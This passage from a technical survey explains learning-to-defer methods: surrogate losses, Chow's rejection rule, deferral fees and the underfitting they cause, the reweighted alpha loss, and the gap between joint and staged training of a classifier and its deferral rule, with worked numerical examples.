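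Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no predictions, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. The last prediction estimates $q$ directly and always lies between 0 and 1, but the class estimates need not sum to 1. This one-vs-all loss is also Bayes-consistent, and in the first CIFAR-10 test it reduced the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01%.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, showed that the unbounded probability estimates come from the symmetry of the deferral loss, not from the softmax. The loss is symmetric in that it treats all $K+1$ outputs alike, so relabelling them changes nothing. They proved that if a consistent loss built in the same way from any symmetric multiclass loss yields probability estimates, those estimates are either unbounded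 or a corrected version of unbounded ones. The quantities to be estimated are not symmetric, since the class probabilities must sum to 1 while the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1.

Their remedy keeps an ordinary softmax for the $K$ classes and leaves the highest-scoring class out of the denominator for $\bot$:

$$\psi_k=\frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{g_j}},\qquad\psi_\bot=\frac{e^{g_\bot}}{e^{g_\bot}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{g_j}-\max_je^{g_j}}$$

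The loss is $-\log\psi_y$ plus a binary cross-entropy that fits $\psi_\bot$ to whether the expert was right. At the optimum, $\psi_k=\eta_k$ and $\psi_\bot=q$, so no division is needed to recover the probabilities. If $s$ is the sum of $e^{g_j}$ over all classes except the leading one and $\bot$, the leading class has $\psi=e^{g}/(e^{g}+s)$, where $g$ is its score, and $\bot$ has the same formula with its own score. The higher score therefore has the higher estimate, and the highest score still gives the decision.

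Cao and colleagues also proved that the excess system loss is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess surrogate loss. The same bound applies to the classifier's error on all cases, including those the system defers. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, the expert was 75% accurate on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. Compared with the 2020 loss, their loss reduced the calibration error for the expert's accuracy from 18.7% to 5.6%, raised coverage from 60% to 93%, and reduced the system's error from 24.1% to 22.5%.

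## Constant costs and fees for asking the expert

So far, the cost of deferring has included only the expert's mistakes. A radiologist's time also costs money, and some hospitals have no record of their radiologists' answers that a learner could use to estimate their accuracy. Without such a record, the simplest approach is to assign every deferral the same cost.

### A fixed price for not answering

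Suppose the system pays a constant $c$, between 0 and 1, whenever it declines to predict, and 1 for a wrong prediction. This is rejection learning, which does not model an expert. The general surrogate gives the true label a weight of 1, every other class 0, and $\bot$ a weight of $1-c$:

$$L_c=-\log p_y(x)-(1-c)\log p_\bot(x)$$

Predicting the likeliest class costs $1-\max_y\eta_y(x)$ on average, and rejecting costs $c$. Rejecting is therefore at least as cheap when

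$$\max_y\eta_y(x)\ \le\ 1-c$$

This is Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. With $c=0.2$, the system should reject any input whose most likely class has a probability of 0.8 or less, so it rejects A (0.5) and predicts on B (0.9).

The loss is lowest at $p_k=\eta_k/(2-c)$ and $p_\bot=(1-c)/(2-c)$. With $c=0.2$, $p_\bot$ is 0.444 at every input, compared with 0.278 for class 1 on A and 0.5 for class 1 on B. An expert who was right 80% of the time on every input would produce the same softmax. The real expert is right only 60% of the time on A, so a constant cost of 0.2 is half the expert's error rate there and makes deferring A look better than it is.

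Since the right weight for $\bot$ is known in advance, a learner could also train an ordinary classifier and reject whenever its highest probability is at most $1-c$. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* that, for cross-entropy, the excess cost of this method is at most $\sqrt{2\times\text{excess cross-entropy}}$. The same trained classifier can be used for every value of $c$.

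### Why a separate rejector failed

A threshold is only as good as the probabilities behind it, and a small model may estimate them badly. For two classes, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri had therefore trained a second function $r(x)$ alongside the classifier in 2016, with the system rejecting when $r(x)\le0$. Ni and colleagues tried to extend this design to more classes. One of their losses, with one of its two constants set to 1, is

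$$\sum_{k\neq y}e^{\,r-(g_y-g_k)}+c\,e^{-\beta r}$$

The first part decreases as the true class's score increases relative to the other classes' scores, and the second part penalises rejection. The constant $\beta$ is positive and must be chosen before training.

To see which rule this loss leads to, fix an input and minimise the expected loss over the class scores first. The best scores are $g_k=\tfrac12\log\eta_k$, which rank the classes correctly, and what remains is

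$$e^{r}S+c\,e^{-\beta r},\qquad S=2\sum_{j<k}\sqrt{\eta_j\eta_k}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives $r=\log(c\beta/S)/(1+\beta)$. The system therefore rejects when $S\ge c\beta$.

With two classes, $S$ depends only on the larger probability, and setting $\beta=2\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$ reproduces Chow's rule. With three or more classes, $S$ also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, although this division should make no difference.

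| Class probabilities | Chow's rule at $c=0.2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input A: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | reject | 1.90 |
| Input B: 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | predict | 0.95 |
| A third input: 0.7, 0.3, 0 | reject | 0.92 |

Predicting on B requires $c\beta > 0.95$, and rejecting the third input requires $c\beta \le 0.92$, so no value of $\beta$ allows both.

Ni and colleagues proved that the logistic version also fails, as does a loss that multiplies the two parts instead of adding $r$ inside the exponent. In an experiment with eight artificial classes and $c=0.05$, they trained the multiplicative loss with two settings of the constant. The setting meant to prevent wrongful rejections rejected 25% of cases, and the one meant to prevent wrongful predictions rejected 46%. Cross-entropy with a threshold rejected 34% and came closest to the lowest possible cost. At $c=0.2$ the first setting rejected nothing. Ni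 and colleagues left open whether any loss of this design is consistent.

### What the extra class settles

With a deferral class, the system compares $g_\bot$ directly with the highest class score, so how the other classes share the remaining probability cannot affect the decision. The system rejects the third input above, where class 1 has a share of $0.7/1.8=0.389$ and $\bot$ has 0.444, but it predicts on B.

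Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives a consistent way to train classification and rejection together without a separate rejector. They wrote that it settles the open problem of Ni and colleagues, but that problem concerned a separate rejector. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) solved it as originally posed in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, which gives consistent losses for a classifier and a separate rejector.

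They also gave an example in which the extra class does worse. Points lie in a disc that a straight line divides in two. On one side both labels are equally likely, so the system should reject. On the other side a second line separates the labels perfectly. A linear classifier with a linear rejector can therefore make the best decision at every point.

Three linear scores cannot do this if the two lines cross inside the disc. The score for $\bot$ would have to equal the score for class 1 on one stretch of the rejection region's edge and the score for class 2 on another. Linear functions that are equal on a stretch of a line are equal on all of it, so the scores for the two classes would also be equal along the whole edge. That edge would then be the boundary between the classes, instead of the second line. A neural network can avoid this with a nonlinear score for $\bot$, so the limitation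 matters most for small models. Even so, when Mao and colleagues tested networks on three image data sets, training the classifier first and the rejector afterwards consistently did better than the extra-class losses. Training both at once did about as well as those losses.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Consistent Multi-Class Classification with Rejection to be Compatible with Arbitrary Losses*, showed that the extra class turns rejection into ordinary classification exactly. Take 100 cases of input A and add 80 more with the label $\bot$, which is $1-c$ for each original case. A classifier's excess error rate on the enlarged data, multiplied by $2-c$, equals its excess cost in the rejection problem. As with the general surrogate, any Bayes-consistent classification loss $\Phi$ can therefore take the place of the log loss:

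$$\Phi(g,y)+(1-c)\,\Phi(g,\bot)$$

Cross-entropy gives $L_c$. Other choices include the mean absolute error and the generalised cross-entropy, which lies between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error. The result also holds when the cost varies with the input.

### A fee on top of the expert's errors

When the expert's answers are on record, a price for the expert's time can be added to the cost of the expert's mistakes. Let $f$ be a fee between 0 and 1, in units of one error. A fee of 0.15 means that 100 consultations cost as much as 15 wrong answers. Deferring now costs $\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]+f$, and the best rule is to defer when

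$$q(x)-f\ \ge\ \max_y\eta_y(x)$$

Mozannar and Sontag mention a fee for asking the expert in one sentence, as an easy addition to their analysis. The general surrogate accommodates it, but the fee changes the weights in a way that turned out to matter. Each action's weight is the largest cost minus that action's own cost. When the expert is wrong, deferring has the largest cost, 1.15, so the wrong classes now have a positive weight.

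| $f=0.15$ | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | $\bot$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label class 1, expert wrong: cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| True label class 1, expert wrong: weight | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| True label class 1, expert right: cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| True label class 1, expert right: weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Input A: expected cost | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Input A: expected weight | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
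| Input B: expected weight | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

On A, class 1 now has the largest expected weight, so the system predicts it instead of deferring. This is correct because the expert's advantage of 0.1 is smaller than the fee. On B, the system still predicts.

Written out, the loss is

$$-\log p_y-f\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k-(1-f)\,\mathbf{1}[m=y]\log p_\bot$$

The middle term rewards the network for giving some probability to every class. This resembles label smoothing, which mixes the true label with a uniform distribution over all classes during training. Here the amount of smoothing depends on the number of classes. The expected weights sum to $1+Kf(1-q)+(1-f)q$, which is 1.69 on input A but would be 7.51 with 100 classes and the same $q$.

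The effect is strongest on a single example that the expert gets wrong. The table shows the softmax that minimises the loss on that example when $f=0.15$.

| Number of classes | Share of the true class | Share of all wrong classes together | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.793 | 0.207 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.460 | 0.540 | 4.69 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.928 | 72.4 |

Without the fee, the true class would have a probability close to 1 and the loss would approach zero. With the fee and 100 classes, the true class still ranks first, but its probability is only 7%. Swapping its probability with that of a wrong class would raise the loss by 2.04, regardless of the number of classes. That increase is more than twice the lowest possible loss with three classes but less than 3% of it with 100, where a network can easily fail to learn this difference while fitting everything else.

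### Underfitting and two ways round it

*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) reports this failure on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A small network could defer to a larger one for a fee, which was varied from 0 to 1. As the fee rose, the small network underfit. Its accuracy fell markedly even on its training images, and its predicted probabilities became more uniform. The loss is still Bayes-consistent, but training on a limited number of examples does not get close enough to its minimum.

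Their version of the loss exaggerates the problem somewhat. It subtracts every cost from the constant $1+f$, which smooths the labels on all examples. The 2020 formula instead subtracts from the largest cost on each example, which smooths the labels only where the expert is wrong. They acknowledge the difference and credit Mozannar with pointing it out.

Two proposed methods train without the fee and add it afterwards. The first estimates the class probabilities $\hat\eta_k$ and the expert's accuracy $\hat q$, then defers when $\hat q-f\ge\max_k\hat\eta_k$, where $f$ is the fee, so the same trained network works for any fee. It estimates $\hat q$ with a separate yes-or-no output because the 2020 loss can give impossible values for it. The second method freezes the classifier and retrains only the deferral score, with the fee included in the expert's cost.

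On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both methods beat the deferral loss at most deferral rates. The gains were largest at high fees, where few cases are worth deferring and the deferral loss did considerably worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. On these images, adjusting the threshold worked slightly better than retraining. Retraining worked better on artificial data with a linear classifier, which could not estimate the probabilities well.

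Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, changed the loss itself. The Bayes rule compares deferral only with the likeliest class, so only that class needs the extra weight. Nobody knows which class that is during training, so they use the one that the network currently ranks highest:

$$-\log p_y-f\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\log\max_{k\le K}p_k-(1-f)\,\mathbf{1}[m=y]\log p_\bot$$

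On input A the expected weights become 0.56, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.51. The decision is the same, and the total of 1.57 no longer depends on the number of classes.

At the minimum of the loss, the network ranks the likeliest class first. The total weight is the same whichever class receives the extra $f(1-q)$, and because $t\log t$ is convex, the lowest attainable loss is smallest when the likeliest class receives it. But the loss is no longer convex in the scores, so training can settle on a second-best class and reinforce that mistake. This can happen only if that class is less than $f(1-q)$ behind the best one, which is 0.06 with the fee and expert of input A, so the harm is limited.

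Liu and colleagues compared the two losses using a simulated expert. On CIFAR-100, the expert was right 94% of the time on half of the classes and guessed on the rest. For CIFAR-10, they say only that the expert was right 94% of the time on the first five classes. The table gives the average cost per 100 test cases, counting errors and fees. The CIFAR-10 columns are for training with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images.

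| Fee | CIFAR-100, 2020 loss | CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2020 loss | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 20.6 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| 0.2 | 25.4 | 22.4 | 15.5 | 13.2 |
| 0.3 | 31.7 | 23.8 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| 0.4 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 19.2 | 15.2 |

The baseline smooths only where the expert is wrong, so the problem affects the original formula too. At a fee of 0.4 on CIFAR-100, both systems deferred 12–13% of cases and incurred about 5 points in fees. Nearly all of the difference comes from wrong answers, with about 30 per 100 cases under the 2020 loss and 20 under the new one. The improvement is smaller with ten classes, as expected from the weights. Without data augmentation, the improvement disappeared on CIFAR-10 at fees of 0.1 and 0.2.

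### How recent work writes the cost

Later papers that allow for a fee usually write the expert's cost as $c(x,y)=\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]+\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the price of an expert's mistake and $\beta$ is the fee. They then use the loss

$$\ell(g,y)+\big(1-c(x,y)\big)\,\ell(g,\bot)$$

where $\ell$ is any suitable classification loss. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* derives it, like the general surrogate, by rewriting the cost as a weighted error count, but with a weight of 1 on the true label and $1-c$ on $\bot$. No wrong class receives any weight, so the smoothing disappears.

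The formula requires costs of at most 1. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.15$, a wrong expert costs 1.15 and the weight on $\bot$ is $-0.15$, which would let the loss fall without limit. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) assumed that normalisation can bring the cost below 1 without loss of generality. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies experts whose availability and accuracy change over time. It normalises the expert's cost by dividing it by the larger of 1 and $\alpha+\beta$, and leaves the classifier's mistakes at a cost of 1.

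Rescaling only the expert's cost changes the problem. On input A the expert's expected cost falls from 0.55 to $0.55/1.15=0.478$, which is below the classifier's 0.5, so the system defers again. The effect is the same as raising the cost of the classifier's mistakes by 15%, and anyone who sets $\beta$ to an actual price should allow for this. Dividing the classifier's cost by 1.15 as well would restore the right decision, but the wrong classes would then need positive weights again.

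Two-stage methods avoid this conflict because they train the classifier first and then treat it as one more expert. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025), which aims to train such systems with fewer expert answers, gives each expert $k$ a weight of $1-c_k$, where $c_k$ is the cost of choosing that expert. For simplicity, the paper counts only errors in $c_k$, but it mentions $\alpha_k\,\mathbf{1}[\text{expert }k\text{ is wrong}]+\beta_k$ as a possible cost. If a fee pushes some costs above 1, dividing all of them by the same constant keeps their order. On input A, dividing by 1.15 gives the classifier an expected weight of 0.565 and the human 0.522, so the classifier decides. Any smoothing is spread over these two options, however many classes there are.

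## Reweighting the examples the expert gets right

The weights in the deferral loss have so far followed from costs. Mozannar and Sontag also proposed a variant with a weight that a practitioner simply chooses. On every example that the expert gets right, it multiplies the classifier's term by a constant $\alpha\ge0$ (unrelated to the price $\alpha$ of an expert's mistake in the cost formula above):

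$$L_{CE}^{\alpha}=-\big(\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[m=y]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\big)\log p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\bot(x)$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary deferral loss. A smaller $\alpha$ encourages deferral and a larger one discourages it. On a single example that the expert gets right, the loss is lowest when the true class's share is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ and $\bot$ has the rest. With $\alpha=0.5$ the shares are one third and two thirds, compared with one half each when $\alpha=1$.

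### The rule that the new loss leads to

Write $a_k(x)$ for the expert's accuracy on input $x$ when the true label is $k$. The overall accuracy is then $q=\sum_k\eta_k a_k$. Class $k$ is the true label with probability $\eta_k$. In that case the term $-\log p_k$ has weight $\alpha$ if the expert is right, which has probability $a_k$, and weight 1 otherwise. Its expected weight is therefore

$$\eta_k\big(\alpha\,a_k+1-a_k\big)=\eta_k\big(1-(1-\alpha)\,a_k\big)$$

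The weight of $\bot$ is still $q$. All the weights together sum to $1+\alpha q$, and as with the general surrogate, each action's share of the optimal softmax is proportional to its weight:

$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k\big(1-(1-\alpha)\,a_k\big)}{1+\alpha q},\qquad p_\bot=\frac{q}{1+\alpha q}$$

The system defers when $q$ is at least the largest class weight, whereas the Bayes rule compares $q$ with the largest $\eta_k$. The two rules agree on every distribution only if $\alpha=1$. Mozannar and Sontag note in their appendix that the loss is not consistent for other values of $\alpha$, but do not derive the deferral rule that then replaces the Bayes rule.

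The table shows the weights for the running examples, assuming that the expert is equally accurate whatever the true class, so that $a_k=q$.

| $\alpha$ | A: class 1 | A: $\bot$ | A: decision | B: class 1 | B: $\bot$ | B: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.6 | defer | 0.18 | 0.8 | defer (wrong) |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 | defer | 0.54 | 0.8 | defer (wrong) |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | defer | 0.90 | 0.8 | predict |
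| 2 | 0.80 | 0.6 | predict (wrong) | 1.62 | 0.8 | predict |

Any $\alpha$ between about 0.87 and 1.33 gives the right decision on both inputs. Such an $\alpha$ would still give the wrong decision on inputs where the classifier and the expert are more closely matched, but those mistakes add little error. With $\alpha=0.9$ and the same assumption about the expert, a wrong deferral raises the error by at most 0.09.

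Smaller values of $\alpha$ can be more harmful. The class weights sum to $1-(1-\alpha)q$, so none of them can exceed $q$ once $q$ reaches $1/(2-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the system defers to any expert who is right at least two thirds of the time, even if the classifier is always right.

Reweighting can also change which class the system predicts. Suppose the class probabilities are those of input A, and the expert recognises class 1 in 45% of its cases and never recognises the other two classes. With $\alpha=0$, class 1 loses 45% of its weight to $\bot$, so the class weights are 0.275, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\bot$ has 0.225. The system then predicts class 2, which is wrong 70% of the time, although class 1 would be wrong only 50% of the time.

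The reweighted loss is still consistent, but for different costs, which few users would choose for their own sake. For $\alpha$ below 1, its weights are those of the general surrogate when a correct prediction costs $1-\alpha$ on every case that the expert would also have got right. With $\alpha=0.5$ on input B, predicting class 1 then has an expected cost of 0.46, of which 0.1 comes from errors and 0.36 from correct predictions, while deferring costs 0.2. For $\alpha$ above 1, correct predictions cost nothing, but when the expert is right, deferring costs $\alpha-1$ and a wrong prediction costs $\alpha$ rather than 1.

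### Why a small model might need a smaller weight

With $\alpha=0$ the loss is plain cross-entropy over $K+1$ labels, where the label is $\bot$ if the expert is right and $y$ otherwise. Of 100 training cases with input A, 60 have the label $\bot$, and under the same assumption as before the other 40 divide into 20, 12 and 8 among the three classes. The loss does not depend on the true labels of the 60 cases.

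This decision rule is crude because the system defers to any expert who is right at least half the time. It therefore defers on both A and B, as the mixture loss does.

Such a rule makes sense because small models have limited capacity, and training with the unweighted loss uses part of it on cases the expert could handle. A small model may be able to classify only one of two groups of cases well, and it should then learn the group that the expert gets wrong.

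Suppose 600 of 1,000 training cases belong to a group on which the expert is always right. On the other 400, the expert guesses among ten classes and is right on 40. The table shows the total weight of the class labels in each group.

| $\alpha$ | Expert's group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 380 |
| 0 | 0 | 360 |

With $\alpha=1$, 60% of the weight on correct classification comes from cases that the system should hand over anyway. A model that used its capacity on them and guessed on the other group would get about 360 of that group's 400 cases wrong. Setting $\alpha=0$ removes that weight, but leaves 40 misleading $\bot$ labels in the other group. A larger model gains less from this change because it has enough capacity to fit both groups. Charusaie and colleagues proved a version of this for joint training in general.

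### The experiment with Gaussian groups

Mozannar and Sontag tested the idea on artificial data with two labels and two groups. The expert knew how to classify one group, and the model was linear. In each of 200 trials they drew the share of each group at random. Within a group the two labels were equally common, and the inputs for each label came from a normal distribution in ten dimensions. They drew its mean and variance in each dimension uniformly between 0 and 10. Each trial had 1,000 training and 1,000 test cases.

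They trained a linear softmax model with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.5 and 1, and compared it with three other methods:

- The confidence baseline trained one linear model to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert was right, then deferred to whichever had the higher estimated accuracy.
- The mixture-of-experts baseline was their implementation of the 2018 approach.
- The oracle knew which group each training case belonged to. It trained its classifier only on the group outside the expert's competence and its deferral rule to tell the two groups apart.

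The best value was $\alpha=0$. The table gives its average advantage in system accuracy.

| Compared with | Advantage of $\alpha=0$, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 6.39 | 3.71 to 9.06 |
| Mixture of experts | 2.01 | 0.14 to 4.06 |
| Oracle | 0.22 | −1.71 to 2.15 |

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, the model only matched the confidence baseline. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to the model still being trained to fit the label everywhere, which a linear model cannot do while also adapting to the expert. The paper mentions only training and test data, so the best of the three values was probably chosen by test accuracy. Choosing this way can inflate the reported accuracy, but the other two values were about six points behind, too large a gap for it to matter much here.

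The gain therefore came entirely from the version the consistency theorem does not cover. The unweighted loss and the confidence baseline, both consistent, performed worse than even the inconsistent mixture loss.

The reweighted loss still had nearly the right optimum on these data. Two cluster centres are typically about 13 units apart, and the standard deviation in each dimension is a little over 2, so the clusters seldom overlap much. If the expert applies one fixed rule to every input, the input then nearly determines whether the expert is right, and $q$ is close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere. When $q=1$, $\bot$ has the largest weight for any $\alpha$ up to 1, and when $q=0$, the class weights are the class probabilities. With unlimited capacity, all three values of $\alpha$ would have led to nearly the same decisions. The experiment shows the benefit of freeing a small model's capacity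 in a setting where $\alpha=0$ barely changes the best decisions. For the CIFAR-10 experts, $q$ was similarly extreme, and $\alpha=0.5$ did better than $\alpha=1$.

Results are less favourable when the expert is fairly good on the cases that the classifier should keep. Mozannar and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ over 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 to get the deferral loss's 89.1% on error-free artificial data in 2023, and separate confidence estimates still did better, at 91.8%. In the version of these data that the paper describes in most detail, the expert is always right on one side of a flat boundary and right 70% of the time on the other, where a linear classifier could be perfect. On the classifier's side, the true class has a weight of $0.3+0.7\alpha$ and $\bot$ has a weight of 0.7, so any $\alpha$ below 0.57 makes the loss favour deferral on both sides. Of the four values tried, only $\alpha=1$ gives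 the right optimum, but it also makes the loss reward fitting labels on the expert's side again.

On an example that the expert gets right, predicting and deferring are both correct, but the deferral loss penalises deferring through $-\log p_y$ and predicting through $-\log p_\bot$. Setting $\alpha=0$ removes only the first penalty. The blended loss has neither, because on such an example it is proportional to $-\log(p_y+p_\bot)$, which approaches zero as the total probability $p_y+p_\bot$ approaches one, however it is divided between the two actions. A tuned version of the blended loss reached 97.9% on the same data. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* found a similar pattern with later deferral losses. On error-free Gaussian data, its realizable-consistent losses came close to 100%, while two baselines without that property did not. On data where errors were unavoidable, the methods performed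 about equally well.

### Choosing α

Since no single value suits every expert and model, Mozannar and Sontag treat $\alpha$ as a setting to choose on validation data, which the model does not train on. The direct way is to train a new model for every candidate value. For large networks they suggest a cheaper procedure:

1. Split the training data into a larger and a smaller part, for example 80% and 20%.
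2. Train on the larger part with $\alpha=1$, keeping the model with the best system performance on the validation data. Ordinary cross-entropy on a network that already has the extra output may work better, and in that case the classifier's own performance is the criterion.
3. For each candidate $\alpha$, start from this model and fine-tune it on the smaller part.
4. For each resulting model, find the cut-off $\tau$ that gives the best system performance on the validation data when the system defers wherever $g_\bot-\max_kg_k\ge\tau$. Keep the best combination of model and cut-off.

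The cut-off can undo some of the bias that $\alpha$ introduces. At the optimum, $g_\bot-\max_kg_k$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the weight of $\bot$ to the largest class weight. With $\alpha=0.5$, this ratio is 1.71 on input A and 1.48 on input B. The usual cut-off of $\tau=0$ corresponds to a ratio of 1, so the system defers on both. Raising $\tau$ to 0.47, a ratio of 1.6, makes the system correctly defer on A and keep B. With $\alpha=0$, the ratios are 3.0 and 4.4. Because B now ranks above A, no cut-off can defer A and keep B. Even with $\alpha=0.5$, a cut-off that works for these two inputs can fail on others, because the size of the bias depends on the expert's accuracy at each input.

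Mozannar and Sontag recommend evenly spaced candidate values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 10. On a problem with two classes, most of these values allow the ideal system to defer only if the cut-off $\tau$ is not 0. The two class weights sum to $1+(\alpha-1)q$, so for any $\alpha$ above 2 the larger weight exceeds $q$, and with $\tau=0$ the system would never defer, even to a perfect expert.

In their chest X-ray experiments they used a similar shortcut, training for three passes through the data with cross-entropy and then one with the reweighted loss. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each of five conditions to maximise the system's area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition receives a higher score than one without it. Using the unweighted deferral loss for the first three passes gave similar results. For hate speech they ran a grid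 search on validation data, and they report results for $\alpha=1$.

Mozannar and Sontag found that fine-tuning often works as well as retraining, especially when the classifier has little to gain from adapting to the expert and the main task is to learn when to defer. In the Gaussian experiment, by contrast, the classifier had to give up accuracy on one group to fit the other. That is difficult for a model first trained to fit both groups and then fine-tuned on only a fifth of the data. Retraining from scratch is safer for such small models and takes little compute.

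## Training jointly or estimating the two accuracies separately

The Bayes rule compares the expert's accuracy with the probability of the most likely class, and separate models can estimate the two. A learner can train one model to predict the label and another to estimate the expert's accuracy, then compare their outputs, as the confidence baseline in the Gaussian experiment does. This approach goes back to *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), though that version did more than compare two confidences.

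### Two models and a comparison

Raghu and colleagues studied screening retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. One network graded each image, and two smaller networks predicted how likely the doctors and the first network were to err. The system ranked the images by predicted human error minus predicted algorithm error, assigned the top-ranked images to the algorithm, and divided the doctors' readings among the rest. With 1,000 images and a budget of 1,000 readings, automating 600 images would leave an average of 2.5 readings for each of the other 400.

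The doctors alone erred on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm alone on about 4%. The best division of work between them lowered the error to about 3.5%, even though the doctors were more accurate than the algorithm on only 5% of the images. Some of that gain came from second opinions on the remaining images rather than from choosing the right decision-maker. The network for human error learned to predict whether doctors disagreed with one another, so it would miss images on which they all made the same mistake.

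Mozannar and Sontag dropped the budget. In their version, the system defers when the second model's estimate $u$ of the expert's accuracy is at least $\max_kp_k$, where $p$ is the classifier's softmax output.

This method is Bayes-consistent too. With cross-entropy for both models, the losses are lowest at $p=\eta$ and $u=q$, where the comparison is the Bayes rule. For models near the minimum, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the excess losses of the classifier and the second model at one input. By Pinsker's inequality, each class probability is off by at most $\sqrt{D_1/2}$, and $u$ by at most $\sqrt{D_2/2}$. A wrong choice between two actions costs at most the sum of the errors in their two estimates. This is at most $\sqrt{D_1+D_2}$ if one action is deferral, and $\sqrt{2D_1}$ if both are classes. Averaging over inputs gives

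$$\text{excess system loss}\ \le\ \sqrt2\,\sqrt{\text{excess of the two losses together}}$$

The constant for the deferral loss was 2. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that both methods are consistent, so their argument for joint training depends on how the methods perform with limited models and limited data.

### What a small classifier loses by ignoring the expert

The example has two labels and two groups of cases, which a straight line divides. In the smaller group, another straight line separates the labels as well as any rule can. The larger group has two clusters. In one, only a complicated curve separates the labels, and in the other, no function of $x$ does. The expert uses side information to classify every case in the larger group correctly.

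A linear classifier trained on its own has to fit all the cases at once. Most of them come from a group that no line can separate, so it will probably fit neither that group nor the smaller one well. The best linear system uses the line that suits the smaller group and defers the larger group to the expert, which gives the same error as the Bayes rule. A perfect model of the expert's accuracy would not fix the separately trained system, because the problem is in the classifier.

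Charusaie and colleagues asked how large this loss can be for two labels. They compared the best jointly chosen classifier and deferral rule against a staged procedure, which first picks the classifier with the lowest error and then the best deferral rule for it. They measured the complexity of a model class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because a line can give any labels to three points that form a triangle, but not to any set of four points.

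The corners of a square show how the staged procedure fails.

| Corner | Share of cases | Label | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 26% | 1 | right |
| Top right | 25% | 0 | right |
| Bottom right | 25% | 1 | right |
| Bottom left | 24% | 0 | wrong |

A line can classify any three corners correctly, but not all four. The staged procedure picks a line that misclassifies only the bottom-left corner, which is the rarest. The expert is also wrong there, so no deferral rule can bring the error below 24%. The best pair of classifier and deferral rule uses a line that misclassifies the top-left corner and defers that corner to the expert, who is correct there, so the pair makes no errors.

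The same construction works for any classifier class $\mathcal H$ with VC dimension $d(\mathcal H)$, provided that the class of deferral rules $\mathcal R$ has a VC dimension of at least 2. Take $d(\mathcal H)+1$ points with labels that no classifier in the class can reproduce, and make the expert wrong on the rarest. As the shares become equal, the gap approaches $1/(d(\mathcal H)+1)$. The full theorem is

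$$\frac{1}{d(\mathcal H)+1}\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ \frac{d(\mathcal R)}{d(\mathcal H)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap under the worst distribution and expert, for the most favourable pair of classes with those dimensions. A linear classifier on ten features has a VC dimension of 11, so in the worst case separate training does at least 8.3 percentage points worse than joint training. For a VC dimension of one million, the lower bound on the worst-case gap is only 0.0001 percentage points.

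Charusaie and colleagues take the upper bound to mean that the gap shrinks when the classifier class is much richer than the class of deferral rules. But the bound holds only for the most favourable classes. Their proof uses classifiers that give label 1 to at most $d(\mathcal H)$ points and rules that defer at most $d(\mathcal R)$ points, and both are very different from neural networks.

A class of classifiers can also have a high VC dimension but little flexibility on the cases that occur in use. Suppose the classifiers can label 1,000 particular images in any way but must give all other images the same label. Their VC dimension is 1,001, but none of those 1,000 images occur in use. Of the patients who do, 51% are healthy, and the expert is always right about them. The other 49% have pneumonia, which the expert always misses. The staged procedure predicts "healthy" for every patient and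 errs on 49%. Predicting "pneumonia" for every patient and deferring the healthy ones to the expert would make no errors, and the deferral class would need to contain only two rules.

A lemma in the same paper, more useful for large models, shows that training the classifier separately loses nothing if the model class contains the best possible classifier, because predicting the most likely label is best on every input the system doesn't defer. In a CIFAR-10 test by Charusaie and colleagues, the advantage of joint training did shrink as the classifier grew.

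### When few examples have the expert's answer

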